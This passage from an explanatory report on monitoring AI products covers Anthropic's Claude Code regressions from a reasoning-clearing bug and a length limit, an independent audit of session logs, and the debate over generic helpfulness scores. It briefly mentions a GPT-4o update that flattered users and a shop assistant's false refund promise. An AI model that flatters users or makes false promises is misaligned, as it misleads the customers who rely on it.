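- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every turn instead, which made Claude forgetful until the fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It removed this four days later because, in combination with other prompt changes, it had made the code worse.

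The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Tests over several weeks had found no harm from the length limit. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed lines of the prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations. As with the GPT-4o update that flattered users, the release tests hadn't measured what went wrong.

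Logging only the model versions would not have explained this incident, because the company had changed settings and instructions around the models. The shop should also log its reasoning settings. Simple counts can help too. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms she reported broadly match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm all her claims.

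### Are generic scores worth tracking?

Many monitoring products include ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, calls such metrics "worse than useless". He has seen teams celebrate a 10% gain in their helpfulness score while users still struggled with basic tasks. He also argues that too many scores on a dashboard distract a team from the few that matter. In *AI and Otel*, an interview on the o11ycast podcast, he lists conciseness scores among the off-the-shelf metrics that mostly add noise.

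Husain instead suggests reading real conversations and counting what goes wrong. Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for the apartment business, did this and found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when people gave dates such as "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for that fault, and the success rate rose from 33% to 95%. A helpfulness score might have been low, but it wouldn't have shown that dates were the problem. The shop's false refund promise could even score well on helpfulness and conciseness, because it is short, friendly and answers the question.

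Companies that sell monitoring tools see more use for general scores. In *Building an LLM evaluation framework*, written for Datadog, Sobolik and Subramanian recommend alerts on measures such as negative sentiment and relevance. Datadog's tool attaches each score to the trace, so an engineer can go from a bad score to the conversation behind it. General scores are also available on the first day, before the team has labelled anything. Even *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* (2025), from the same collection of advice as *AI Evals*, makes an exception for using them to find interesting traces.

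Neither side offers a controlled comparison. Husain bases his case on his work with more than 30 companies. He sells consulting and courses on the alternative, while Datadog sells the dashboards. Much of the published criticism also comes from Husain and his co-authors. Arize, which also sells monitoring tools, makes the same point about overall helpfulness scores but cites him on the value of reading traces. Airbnb's engineers, who are more independent, also warn that a generic helpfulness score can give false confidence.

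The shop can test a generic score on its own product by checking whether the score is clearly lower for replies its expert has already marked bad than for those marked good. If it is, the score can help choose which replies people read. If it isn't, the shop can't tell from a change in the score whether customers are getting worse replies, and shouldn't use it to raise alarms.
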